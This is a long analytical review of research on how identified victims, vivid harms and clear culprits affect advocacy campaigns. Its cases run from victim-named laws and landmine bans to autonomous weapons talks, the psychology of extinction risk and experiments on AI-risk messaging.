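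A bill's good prospects can also lead to its being named after a victim. Politicians who want a bill to pass have an incentive to name it after a sympathetic victim, and a grieving family is more attracted to a bill that seems likely to pass. A fair test would follow comparable bills from their introduction, some with a victim's name and some without, and count how many of each became law. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much the name helps. This is also true of recent AI laws that campaigners link to named victims.

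Passing a law quickly also doesn't mean it will protect anyone. *Megan's Law* (Zgoba and colleagues, 2008) compared sexual offenders released in New Jersey before and after the law of that name took effect, and found no sign that it had reduced reoffending. Griffin and Miller (2008) called such measures "crime control theater" in a paper on AMBER Alerts, the public bulletins about abducted children that are named after a girl murdered in Texas. After a horrifying case, people demand an immediate response, and legislators can meet that demand with a measure that sounds right. The child in the news is rarely typical of the people at risk. Most adults who sexually abuse children are relatives or acquaintances, and a register of strangers would not reveal them.

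## Studies of which issues campaigns adopt and win

Research on international campaigns, like a list of laws named after victims, mostly leaves out failures. Most researchers start from a campaign they know succeeded, such as the one against landmines, and work backwards to its causes. Suppose 18 out of 20 successful campaigns were about bodily harm. This would not support Keck and Sikkink's thesis if 18 out of 20 failed campaigns were about bodily harm too.

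Even a real difference would show only that the pattern exists, not that public sympathy caused it. Studying issues that never became campaigns can help identify the cause, because researchers can learn who turned them down and why.

### Who decides what becomes a campaign

Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, held focus groups with practitioners in human security, a field concerned with threats to people rather than to states. It includes arms control, human rights and humanitarian aid. The researchers wanted to know how the powerful organisations at the centre of these networks choose their issues. The practitioners named five sets of factors:

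- the people promoting the issue, such as how credible they are
- the organisation that might adopt it, such as what its mandate allows
- the wider political context
- the issue itself, such as who suffers and whether anyone has a solution
- relations within the network, such as which other organisations already work on the issue

When they discussed whether particular issues deserved a campaign, they referred to the last two much more consistently than to the others.

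This partly supports Keck and Sikkink, because the people who choose issues say that an issue's characteristics matter. But Carpenter and colleagues argue that relations within the network help determine how practitioners perceive those characteristics. An issue may look too complicated to solve until a respected organisation adopts it. If so, adoption partly produces the perceived characteristics that are supposed to explain it.

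People describing their own decisions in focus groups may make them sound more principled or more strategic than they were. But these practitioners also discussed issues that had made no progress, which a study of only successful campaigns can't include.

In *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise* (2009), the political scientist Clifford Bob argues that a grievance usually has little chance of becoming an international cause until a *gatekeeper*, such as Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch, takes it up. Gatekeepers have staff to document abuses, credibility, and access to journalists and officials. They also reject many of the claims that reach them, often because a claim doesn't fit the organisation's expertise, culture or methods. Amnesty deliberated for a long time before it campaigned against female genital mutilation, because the issue had a large cultural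 component and Amnesty was used to other kinds of rights. The Dalits of South Asia, once called Untouchables, number about 250 million by Bob's count, and gatekeepers neglected them for decades.

In 2001 Human Rights Watch published some of its own criteria, which Bob quotes. They include how severe the abuses are, whether researchers can get into the country, whether the abusers are open to outside influence, and whether the organisation's work is politically balanced. Of these, only severity has much to do with the victims' suffering.

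Bob also describes arguments inside these organisations over which issues to adopt. Junior staff have the most contact with victims and often become committed to their cause. Managers make the decisions, but they rarely meet the victims and think more about the organisation's long-term interests. If sympathy for identified victims drove the choice of issues, one would expect the staff who know the victims to have more say.

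Bob notes that an organisation may choose a problem first and then look for victims who exemplify it. A researcher who later found a moving individual story at the centre of the campaign could easily mistake that story for the reason the organisation chose the problem.

The public still matters, because managers need donations and press coverage and so may choose issues they expect to move people. Their beliefs about what moves people could therefore shape which campaigns exist, even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose donors respond equally to identified and statistical victims, but every manager thinks donors respond more to identified ones. Organisations would then campaign mostly for identified victims, and most successful campaigns would have such victims because few others were started.

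Bob's account also fits some organisations better than others. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes more than twenty permanent digital groups, such as MoveOn in the United States and GetUp in Australia, which test messages and campaigns on their members to see which are most popular. Some organisations also let members start their own petitions. Campaigners with a moving appeal could therefore succeed without first persuading a manager at Amnesty. But signing a petition takes seconds, and people who have joined a campaigning group are already unusually willing to respond, so popularity among members is weak evidence of how a government or the wider public will react.

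### Dying children and blinded soldiers

Pneumonia kills more young children than any other infectious disease, over 700,000 under the age of five each year according to UNICEF. Diarrhoea kills more than 400,000. These children are innocent and vulnerable, they suffer visibly, and any hospital in a poor country could supply a name and a photograph. Yet neither disease has produced an international campaign on the scale of the one against polio. When governments resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, it was paralysing about 350,000 children a year, while pneumonia was killing several times that number.

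So being easy to identify isn't enough to get campaigners to take up victims' cause. A defender of the psychology could reply that these children could be identified, but that nobody has yet made one of them famous. That wouldn't explain why campaigners choose other children.

One likely reason is that nobody in particular is to blame. A child who dies of pneumonia may have been malnourished, breathed smoke from a cooking fire and lived a day's walk from the nearest clinic, which had no oxygen. Nobody is to blame for polio either, but campaigns against it had a cheap vaccine and a definite end point, whereas reducing deaths from pneumonia requires dozens of improvements to health care and living conditions.

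When Médecins Sans Frontières did campaign about pneumonia, in 2015, children were no sicker than before, but it had found somebody to blame. It accused Pfizer and GSK of charging too much for the vaccine against pneumococcus, a common cause of the disease, and both companies later cut the price for humanitarian organisations.

Problems that attract little campaigning can still get help. Donor governments have paid for vaccines against pneumococcus and rotavirus, a major cause of diarrhoea, in many poor countries. Officials can decide on such programmes by comparing costs with lives saved, even when the public has no strong feelings about them.

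States banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross took up the issue in 1989. In October 1995, states adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate.

Supporters of the ban on blinding laser weapons had few victims to point to, and the ban mainly protects soldiers. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings at which experts discussed the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects of the weapons. It used their conclusions to persuade governments and did not rely on a public outcry. The United States at first opposed the ban but became a leading supporter.

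A campaign can therefore win without identified victims, at least when it is aimed at governments. Feeling may still have mattered, because although the weapon was new, everyone knows what blindness is and most people dread it. Campaigners could also argue that the injury was permanent, that no prosthesis would help, and that blinded veterans would need care for the rest of their lives. When diplomats discussed the weapons in the 1970s alongside other future weapons, the subject seemed much less urgent than napalm, which had already burned people.

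Another explanation is that armies gave up little under the ban on blinding laser weapons. Some states wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the ban was limited to those. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

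### The campaign against killer robots

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In 2009, academics and other experts formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to warn about them, but governments paid little attention. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2011 and later coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition. In 2013 a UN investigator raised the subject at the Human Rights Council, and a year later the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began to discuss it.

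The campaign could point to no known victims in either 2009 or 2013, so victims can't explain why the issue gained attention when it did. A gatekeeper's decision can explain the timing, but armed drones were also in the news far more by 2013, which may have influenced both Human Rights Watch and the diplomats.

Many of the campaigners against autonomous weapons had worked against landmines or cluster bombs, and they reused what had succeeded. They asked for a treaty banning a type of weapon and took the request to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with the option of going elsewhere if it failed there, as the earlier campaigns had done. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, show that the campaigners also reused the main argument. The laws of war forbid armies to attack civilians deliberately or to use weapons that can't be aimed at military targets,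 a rule known as the *principle of distinction*. Opponents of landmines had argued that a mine can't tell a soldier's foot from a child's, and opponents of autonomous weapons argued that a machine can't reliably recognise a civilian, because doing so takes judgement and an understanding of the situation.

The argument was harder to illustrate for autonomous weapons. Doctors in field hospitals had counted landmine injuries and photographed people who had lost limbs, but nobody had comparable figures or photographs for these weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, backed *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones hunt down and kill people. The film attracted a large audience, but its victims were fictional.

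Real victims would have solved only part of this problem. Landmines and blinding lasers leave characteristic injuries, but a missile leaves the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target. A photograph of the body would therefore not show what the campaign objects to.

The weapon itself is hard to recognise for the same reason. Autonomy is a capability that almost any weapon could have. Two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, and the same drone may choose its own targets one day and wait for orders the next. Diplomats have argued for years about what exactly a ban would cover. The name "killer robots" gave the campaign a simple image, and newspapers often illustrated it with the Terminator. But this made the danger look like science fiction, and opponents of a treaty could say that it was too early to regulate weapons that did not exist, although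 simple versions did. Rosert and Sauer give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and picks out its own targets.

### Arguing from dignity

Rosert and Sauer oppose autonomous weapons but think the campaign relied too heavily on harm to civilians. If the objection is that machines can't recognise civilians, it will no longer apply once they can, which Rosert and Sauer consider unlikely but not impossible. Until then, campaigners who use the argument end up speculating about future technology. The argument also invites a compromise in which armies use the weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas. And it implies that there is nothing wrong with letting a machine kill soldiers.

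They prefer to argue from human dignity. In their view, a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object or a data point, because it does not understand what it means to take a life. They consider this wrong whether the person is a civilian or a soldier, and however accurate the machine is, so they believe people should always make decisions about life and death.

Rosert and Sauer argue that it matters who or what decides to kill, even though the victim dies either way. A death nobody intended or thought about is arbitrary, they say, and so denies the victim recognition as a human being. They think the difference matters even more for the society doing the killing, because citizens may stop caring about the people their country kills if no soldier has to bear responsibility for the deaths.

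The first half of this answer seems weaker to me than the second in one respect, because soldiers in ordinary wars also die from shells that nobody aimed at them personally.

The second half doesn't have that problem, because it concerns what happens to the society that fires the weapon.

Other critics object that dignity is vague and has little place in a treaty about the laws of war. Rosert and Sauer reply that lawyers already work with vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering, and that campaigners can take the issue to other parts of the UN, where dignity carries more weight. They also expect the public to react strongly, citing polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. Those polls show that people dislike the weapons, but not that an appeal to dignity would persuade people who don't already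 dislike them. Later polling for the campaign is slightly more helpful, because opponents mainly said that the weapons would cross a moral line.

The proposal on autonomous weapons departs from Keck and Sikkink's thesis that campaigns against bodily harm are more likely to succeed. It is based on an objection to how a person dies, and would apply even if autonomous weapons injured fewer people than human soldiers do. If a campaign won on that basis, bodily harm would not explain its success.

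### Where the UN talks stand

Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes an Amnesty official calling the weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting such negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Governments instead agreed only to spend two more years developing an "instrument", and have yet to decide whether it will be legally binding.

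The campaign had many supporters. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations a month earlier, and that by the campaign's count more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. In 2020 only about 30 had supported a ban. The obstacle was that the CCW works by consensus, so a few countries can block what the others want. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate start to binding negotiations.

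Governments' support therefore grew substantially without a famous victim, although reports that armies were already using such weapons may have contributed. It is less clear whether a famous victim would have changed the outcome. Autonomous weapons could give armies faster reactions and drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals, so a ban would require armies to give up far more than the ban on blinding lasers did. Landmine campaigners avoided the consensus rule by negotiating a separate treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

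There may already be victims of weapons that choose their own targets, but it is difficult to prove who they are. Anews points out that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in an individual attack. A campaign could name someone killed by a drone and still be unable to show that the drone chose the target, which it would need to do to use that person as an identified victim.

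### Why bodily harm might help

According to Bob's summary of existing research, in the typical successful human rights case a state has killed, tortured or discriminated against people, the chain of causes is short, and other countries already recognise the right in question. A case in which police torture a prisoner meets all these conditions, so we can't tell from such a case whether the campaign succeeded because the injury was vivid, someone was clearly to blame, the victim was innocent, or the law already forbade torture.

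Less typical cases help to separate these readings. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Issue | Vivid injury? | Clear culprit? | Innocent victims? | Law to build on? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Yes | Yes, armies that lay them | Yes | Yes, protection of civilians | Ban in 1997 |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes, armies that use them | Mostly soldiers | Yes, rule against unnecessary suffering | Ban in 1995 |
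| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, nuclear-armed states | Yes | Yes, protection of civilians | Ban in 2017, which no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Tobacco | Yes | Yes, cigarette companies | Disputed, as most chose to smoke | Little | Treaty in 2003 |
| Poor countries' debt | No | Yes, lenders | Yes | Little | Lenders cancelled large debts |
| Pneumonia and diarrhoea | Yes | No | Yes | Weak, a general right to health | Little campaigning |
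| Autonomous weapons | Nothing distinctive | Disputed | Yes, if civilians | Disputed | No treaty yet |

The vividness of a harm poorly explains which issues campaigns adopt and win. Children's deaths did not produce a large campaign, while the campaign for debt relief succeeded without any characteristic injury to photograph. Having innocent victims seems to help but is not necessary, since the ban on blinding lasers mainly protects soldiers. Existing law probably helps campaigns succeed faster, as Clark found for killings by governments, but campaigners against debt and tobacco had little law to start from.

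The presence of a clear culprit is the factor that fits the table best. This would be consistent with Keck and Sikkink's emphasis on a short causal chain. It also suggests that anger may matter at least as much as pity. In Small and Loewenstein's experiment on punishment, people were angrier at a wrongdoer who had already been selected than at one who had yet to be. The dispute over autonomous weapons also fits, because it is hard to name a clear culprit when a commander, a programmer and a manufacturer could each blame the others for an unlawful death.

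Seven cases chosen because they are well known can't settle the question, however, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows which campaigns won, which could bias the entries. Whether an issue has a clear culprit also depends partly on campaigners. Médecins Sans Frontières found one for pneumonia by focusing on the price of a vaccine, and a determined campaigner could probably find one for most problems. A clear culprit may therefore reflect the skill of the campaign rather than the nature of the issue.

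A fairer test would hold the victims constant. Researchers could collect cases from the same prisons of deaths from beatings by guards and deaths from heat or untreated illness, including cases that no organisation took up. They could then compare how often each kind led to a campaign and then to a change in policy. If beatings led to far more campaigns than equally well-photographed deaths from heat, vividness could not explain the difference. It would still be hard to separate the effect of blame from that of existing law, because the law forbids beatings much more clearly than it forbids hot cells.

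## What the theories predict for future victims and human extinction

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can count how often visible victims have helped a campaign against it. Psychologists' theories still yield predictions, but these conflict, and the research behind the theories concerns sick children, refugees and road deaths.

If people need images to care, they should care little about extinction. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) makes this argument, drawing on the journalist Bryan Walsh. People judge risks by their emotional memories, and nobody remembers an extinction. But most people have seen films about the end of the world, so they may have plenty of images and associate them with fiction. Vivid details also made no difference in Jenni and Loewenstein's tests.

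The uncertainty of extinction should also weaken concern. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of going extinct this century. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 400 million deaths, but by far the most likely outcome is no extinction. People who give extra weight to certain outcomes would be expected to care less about this risk than about 400 million certain deaths. Many of the students who gambled on the leaking train were also attracted by the chance that nobody would die.

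People also have to make decisions about extinction in advance, since nobody would be left afterwards. If people only think hard about blame and responsibility after a disaster, they will never do so about extinction. This is a weak reason to expect indifference, though, because Jenni and Loewenstein's participants leaned towards prevention.

The proportion effect instead predicts strong concern, because extinction would kill everyone in the largest reference group. But people also judge remedies by proportions. A treaty that lowered the risk from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives on average, yet "one percentage point" sounds small. Campaigners could say with equal accuracy that the treaty removes a fifth of the risk.

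If people become less sensitive to each additional death as the toll rises, they should care greatly about a catastrophe that kills most of humanity and only slightly more about one that kills everyone. With an illustrative exponent of 0.5, the deaths of the last 20% of humanity make up about 11% of the total loss. That share rises only to 20% for someone who values every life equally, and to about 23% with an exponent of 1.2, where each additional death matters more than the one before. The exponent would have to exceed 3 for the last fifth to matter more than the other four-fifths. So even people who feel no numbness will see extinction as only somewhat worse than near-extinction if they are just counting deaths.

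### When the audience is among the victims

Most of this research is about helping strangers, but in an extinction the audience would die too.

Slovic quotes a description of compassion as "a fragile flower, easily crushed by self-concern". Self-concern discourages people from giving money to strangers, but it gives everyone a reason to prevent human extinction, even those who feel no compassion for eight billion strangers.

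Victims of human extinction also fit the definition of statistical victims poorly. Nobody knows whether extinction will happen, but everyone alive at the time would be a victim. A campaigner could therefore address any reader by name as a potential victim, and we can't infer from research on named strangers how readers would respond to that.

Self-interest has limits as a motive. It gives people no reason to prevent a catastrophe that will happen after they die, though they may worry about their grandchildren. People may also leave the work to others, since they benefit from a safer world whether or not they helped. And frightened people sometimes avoid a subject instead of acting on it.

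### Whether extinction seems worse than losing most of humanity

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end a future that might be very long and very good.

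Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his expectation in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and the 99% with 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

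Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth stated that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Version | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose main cause is reducing existential risk (71) |
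|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected. Every altered version raised that share significantly, except the sterility version among Americans and the excellent-future version among people already devoted to the cause.

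Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future. The effect of the reminder supports the point about neglect, although its explicit statement that extinction would leave humanity no future comes close to suggesting an answer. Among participants who read the reminder, about half of the British and most of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

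The evidence that participants felt for the victims is less clear, because they may have been thinking of themselves. Going from safety to an 80% chance of dying is worse for any individual than going from an 80% chance to certain death. The zebra and sterility versions removed the threat to participants' own lives, so they would reduce the influence of self-interest as well as compassion. Answers to the plain version also don't show psychic numbing, since someone who valued every life equally and ignored the future would answer the same way.

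Schubert and colleagues used an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups to recruit people devoted to reducing existential risk, so many of these participants had probably already encountered Parfit's argument. The researchers suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may motivate people to work on preventing it, but people may also adopt this view after they get involved.

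The same researchers suggest the public's answers could partly explain why society spends so little on preventing extinction. This seems doubtful, because someone who thinks the death of 80% of humanity is almost as bad as extinction has ample reason to prevent both. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans considered extinction bad. On average, participants also thought funding its prevention was more important than funding areas such as education and health care. Parfit's view matters more for choosing whether to prevent a danger that would leave survivors or one that would not.

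### Bad, fairly likely and still not the top priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people don't consider extinction especially unlikely. The median estimate of its probability over about the next century was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 people in China. They cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk whose median estimate was 6%. But the public's estimates may depend heavily on wording. In an older survey that asked for a time frame for extinction, only 3.1% of people gave 100 years or less.

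When the researchers asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when a separate group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Seeing the issues side by side may have reminded them of people who already need help.

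Coleman and colleagues then tried to raise extinction's priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said at what probability preventing the death of everyone in a city of one million would become the top priority. All participants then answered the same question about humanity. Starting with the city lowered the median threshold for humanity from 20% to 9.5%. That drop was modest given that humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city, and the city question did not significantly change how participants ranked extinction against other issues.

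Another experiment, with 568 Americans, included a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The lesson did not change the probability people required or the priority they gave extinction, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. In *Sympathy and callousness*, a lesson about bias also did not increase gifts to statistical victims.

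Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. Two groups compared preventing extinction with the same five issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favoured preventing extinction. In the city experiment, participants who had not read about the city leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (0.54). In the other experiment, participants who had no lesson leaned towards current problems (−0.68). The second group estimated the probability of extinction before setting priorities, and the first group did so afterwards. The order of the questions may have mattered more than either the reading or the lesson.

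A belief that acting is futile may also discourage people. Of the Americans surveyed, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But on a seven-point scale of ability to make a meaningful difference, participants rated governments 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. So even if people already want a government to act, campaigners may need to persuade them that they can influence it.

### Giving something up for future people

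Participants in Coleman's research rated the duty to protect future generations among the strongest reasons for considering extinction bad, but they didn't have to give anything up to do so. *Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would give up money for later groups. Players took money from a shared pool, which refilled for the next group only if they left enough in it. Players who decided individually almost always exhausted the pool, mainly because a minority took far too much, but groups consistently preserved it when they decided by a binding vote.

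So most players were willing to give up some money for later players who had no name or face. By voting, they could restrain the minority and be sure that their own sacrifice would not be wasted. The stakes were small, however, and the next generation was made up of other participants in the study, not people yet to be born.

### Wiener on rare catastrophes

Many people can ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, by each taking too much. Societies can overcome this *tragedy of the commons* by learning from experience. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies neglect rare global catastrophes because they lack such experience. He attributes the neglect to three causes: people have no examples to bring to mind, they are numb to mass death, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if the catastrophe would also destroy the courts.

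Wiener argues that the public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, but that experts worry more about rare catastrophes. Coleman's results support this only in part. The public's estimates of the probability of extinction resemble those of experts, but many experts would make preventing extinction the top priority at a much lower probability than the public would.

Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that people can't learn from such a catastrophe, not that the danger is uncertain. Societies deal with many uncertain dangers by trial and error, tightening the rules after an accident, but extinction would leave nobody to tighten them. He also warns that precautions can create other catastrophic risks. For example, if only careful developers paused work on advanced AI, careless ones might take the lead.

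### Whether favouring known people is a mistake

Slovic treats weak concern for statistical victims as a defect in human psychology, but philosophers disagree about whether it is always a mistake. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would give a future death less weight if it is less likely, but not because nobody knows beforehand who will die.

*Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2010) cites philosophers who distrust intuitions about whom to help. Peter Unger used about fifty thought experiments to argue that these intuitions often conflict with values people would hold after careful thought. Joshua Greene argues that a child drowning nearby moves us more than millions starving abroad because our ancestors evolved in small groups and had little contact with distant strangers. But evolution presumably also gave us our concern for the drowning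 child, which nobody wants to discard, so an evolutionary origin can't by itself show that an intuition is wrong.

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named the opposing intuition the *rule of rescue*. People feel obliged to save an identified person from imminent death even when the money could save more lives elsewhere. A defender of the rule can argue that people benefit from living in a society that they know won't abandon them. A consequentialist can accept that benefit but will ask how many statistical deaths it is worth.

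Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon offer a more direct defence. They ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a policy, and compare individuals' complaints without adding them up. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or buy equipment that lowers the risk of death for each of 1,000 miners by one in 200. The equipment would save five lives on average, but the trapped miner faces certain death and each of the others only a small extra risk. On one version of contractualism, the trapped miner therefore has the strongest complaint, and the company should rescue him.

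Critics reply that about five of the others will die without the equipment, and each will lose as much as the trapped miner would. If their names were in a sealed envelope, opening it would not change what happened to them, so it is hard to see why it should change what the company owes them.

Both sides can support protecting living people from extinction, since a 5% risk of death would give every person alive a serious complaint. They differ more over people who might never be born. Parfit thought the loss of humanity's future made extinction far worse than near-extinction. Contractualists find it harder to count that loss, because someone who never exists can't reject a policy.

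### Law as a substitute for feeling

Slovic concluded in 2007 that moral argument and law must compel action when feelings do not. He and his co-authors later proposed ways to do this for genocide and other mass abuses. They suggested that governments commit in advance to sanctions that begin automatically once killings reach a certain scale. In one example, ten deaths would trigger a UN investigation, and a hundred would give the investigators more authority. Another proposal would require states to publish a plan for responding to a genocide, with its costs and benefits, and to justify any failure to act. Environmental impact statements similarly require officials to consider harm without forbidding it.

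A law triggered by a death toll cannot prevent extinction if the first deaths come too late. A law on AI would need another trigger, such as a dangerous ability discovered in a test. Officials could more easily adopt the duty to deliberate, since they can weigh costs and benefits before anyone dies. But Coleman's lesson in weighing costs and benefits did not change people's priorities. Officials with more time and expert staff might respond differently, though that is only a hope.

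Slovic's own example shows the main weakness of relying on law. If governments ignore deaths because of their interests, they can ignore a treaty for the same reason. The UN adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the United States took forty years to ratify a weakened version, even though Senator William Proxmire made 3,211 speeches in its favour. It did so only after President Reagan backed the treaty to make up for his embarrassing visit to a cemetery where SS officials were buried. When Iraq was destroying its rural Kurdish population, Reagan's administration sided with Saddam Hussein, partly for economic and political reasons.

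Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that their more ambitious proposals may not be politically viable. They hope that voters who learn about psychic numbing will realize they want their governments to stop genocide, and will press for reform. But legal reform still depends on voters caring enough to demand it.

Institutions designed to act when the public feels little also raise a question of consent. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, urges scholars to acknowledge their moral assumptions and make the field's judgements more democratic. Officials who spent heavily for the sake of people who may never be born would be relying on something like Parfit's view, which fewer than a quarter of the British participants expressed unprompted. They would not need it to justify protecting people already alive.

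## Experiments and surveys on messages about AI risk

Lessons in weighing probabilities did not make extinction a higher priority. Campaigners on AI have tried other approaches, including telling the story of one victim, warning about jobs and describing something AI systems had already done.

These approaches differ in whether the victim is identified and whether the harm is real (has already happened), near in time, and relevant to the reader. These four properties are easy to confuse. Suppose police in another country arrested a named man last month because facial recognition software mistook him for a thief. He is identified, and the harm is real and recent, but a reader who lives elsewhere may see no danger to herself. If she expects AI to take her job next year, that harm is near and relevant to her, but it isn't real yet. If AI kills everyone in 2060, a reader who is now twenty would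 probably die, so the harm is relevant to that reader, but it is neither real nor near.

### One victim or a statistic

Tabi Ward led the closest equivalent of the Rokia experiments for her honours thesis. Its summary, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a risk from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

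All the stories raised concern, and those about one victim raised it more, but only by 0.06 of a point on the concern scale (p = .016). The average would rise by the same amount if 6 readers in 100 moved up one point and the rest did not change.

Ward's team also asked readers how vivid each story was and how controllable the risk seemed. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 effect, and controllability for almost none of it, so the team concluded that stories about one victim raise concern by being more vivid. This is plausible, but the same readers rated both vividness and concern, and a reader alarmed by a story for some other reason might also have called it vivid. Jenni and Loewenstein had found no effect of vividness, but their studies could hardly have detected an effect this small.

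A caption in the summary describes the stories about one victim as *less* vivid, which contradicts the team's conclusion. The caption is probably wrong. In the analysis, the statistical stories reduced concern through their effect on vividness, which makes sense if readers found them less vivid and vividness increases concern. The caption also numbers the two kinds of story differently from the analysis, so somebody may have swapped the labels. One of the researchers says in the discussion below the summary that the data and code are public, so anyone can check.

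The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was set in the future, whereas the other stories about victims came from news reports, so a victim apparently doesn't have to be real for a story to cause concern. But nobody has been harmed in this way, so the person in the story is not an identified victim in the usual sense, and the result is better evidence for the effect of vividness than for the effect of identification. The story may also have done best because a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake.

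Some readers doubted that the findings would help people who warn about extinction. One reader on the forum LessWrong thought that accounts of how AI might kill everyone seem to backfire when they become too specific. Another argued that concern is worth raising only if people come to understand something true. That objection applies most strongly to stories about invented victims, because campaigners can make such stories as frightening as they like.

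### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared themes instead of victims. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each theme: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

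On average, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children came second, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages without measuring how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 11%. If respondents can sense the difference, they will keep choosing the jobs message, and the extinction message will get a low score even though it would persuade almost as many people. The ranking could be the same if neither message would persuade anyone. Respondents also only judged the messages and had no petition to sign.

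Showing people the messages side by side may have hurt the extinction message in particular. In Coleman's surveys, Americans also gave extinction a much higher priority when they judged it alone than when they ranked it against other issues. Most people will see a campaign's message by itself, on a poster or in a news report.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about a theme. One line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often. The line tells one person's story in the first person, so its poor result is also weak evidence against the idea that a single victim always helps. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the way a message presented it.

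The researchers offer three reasons why messages about extinction did badly: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The first reason fits their results poorly, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. This result suggests that people don't reject a danger merely because it would kill a great many of them. They may find it easier to see how a weapon would kill that many people.

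It's also doubtful that messages about jobs did best because people feared losing their own. Respondents aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of relatives, or just cared about other people.

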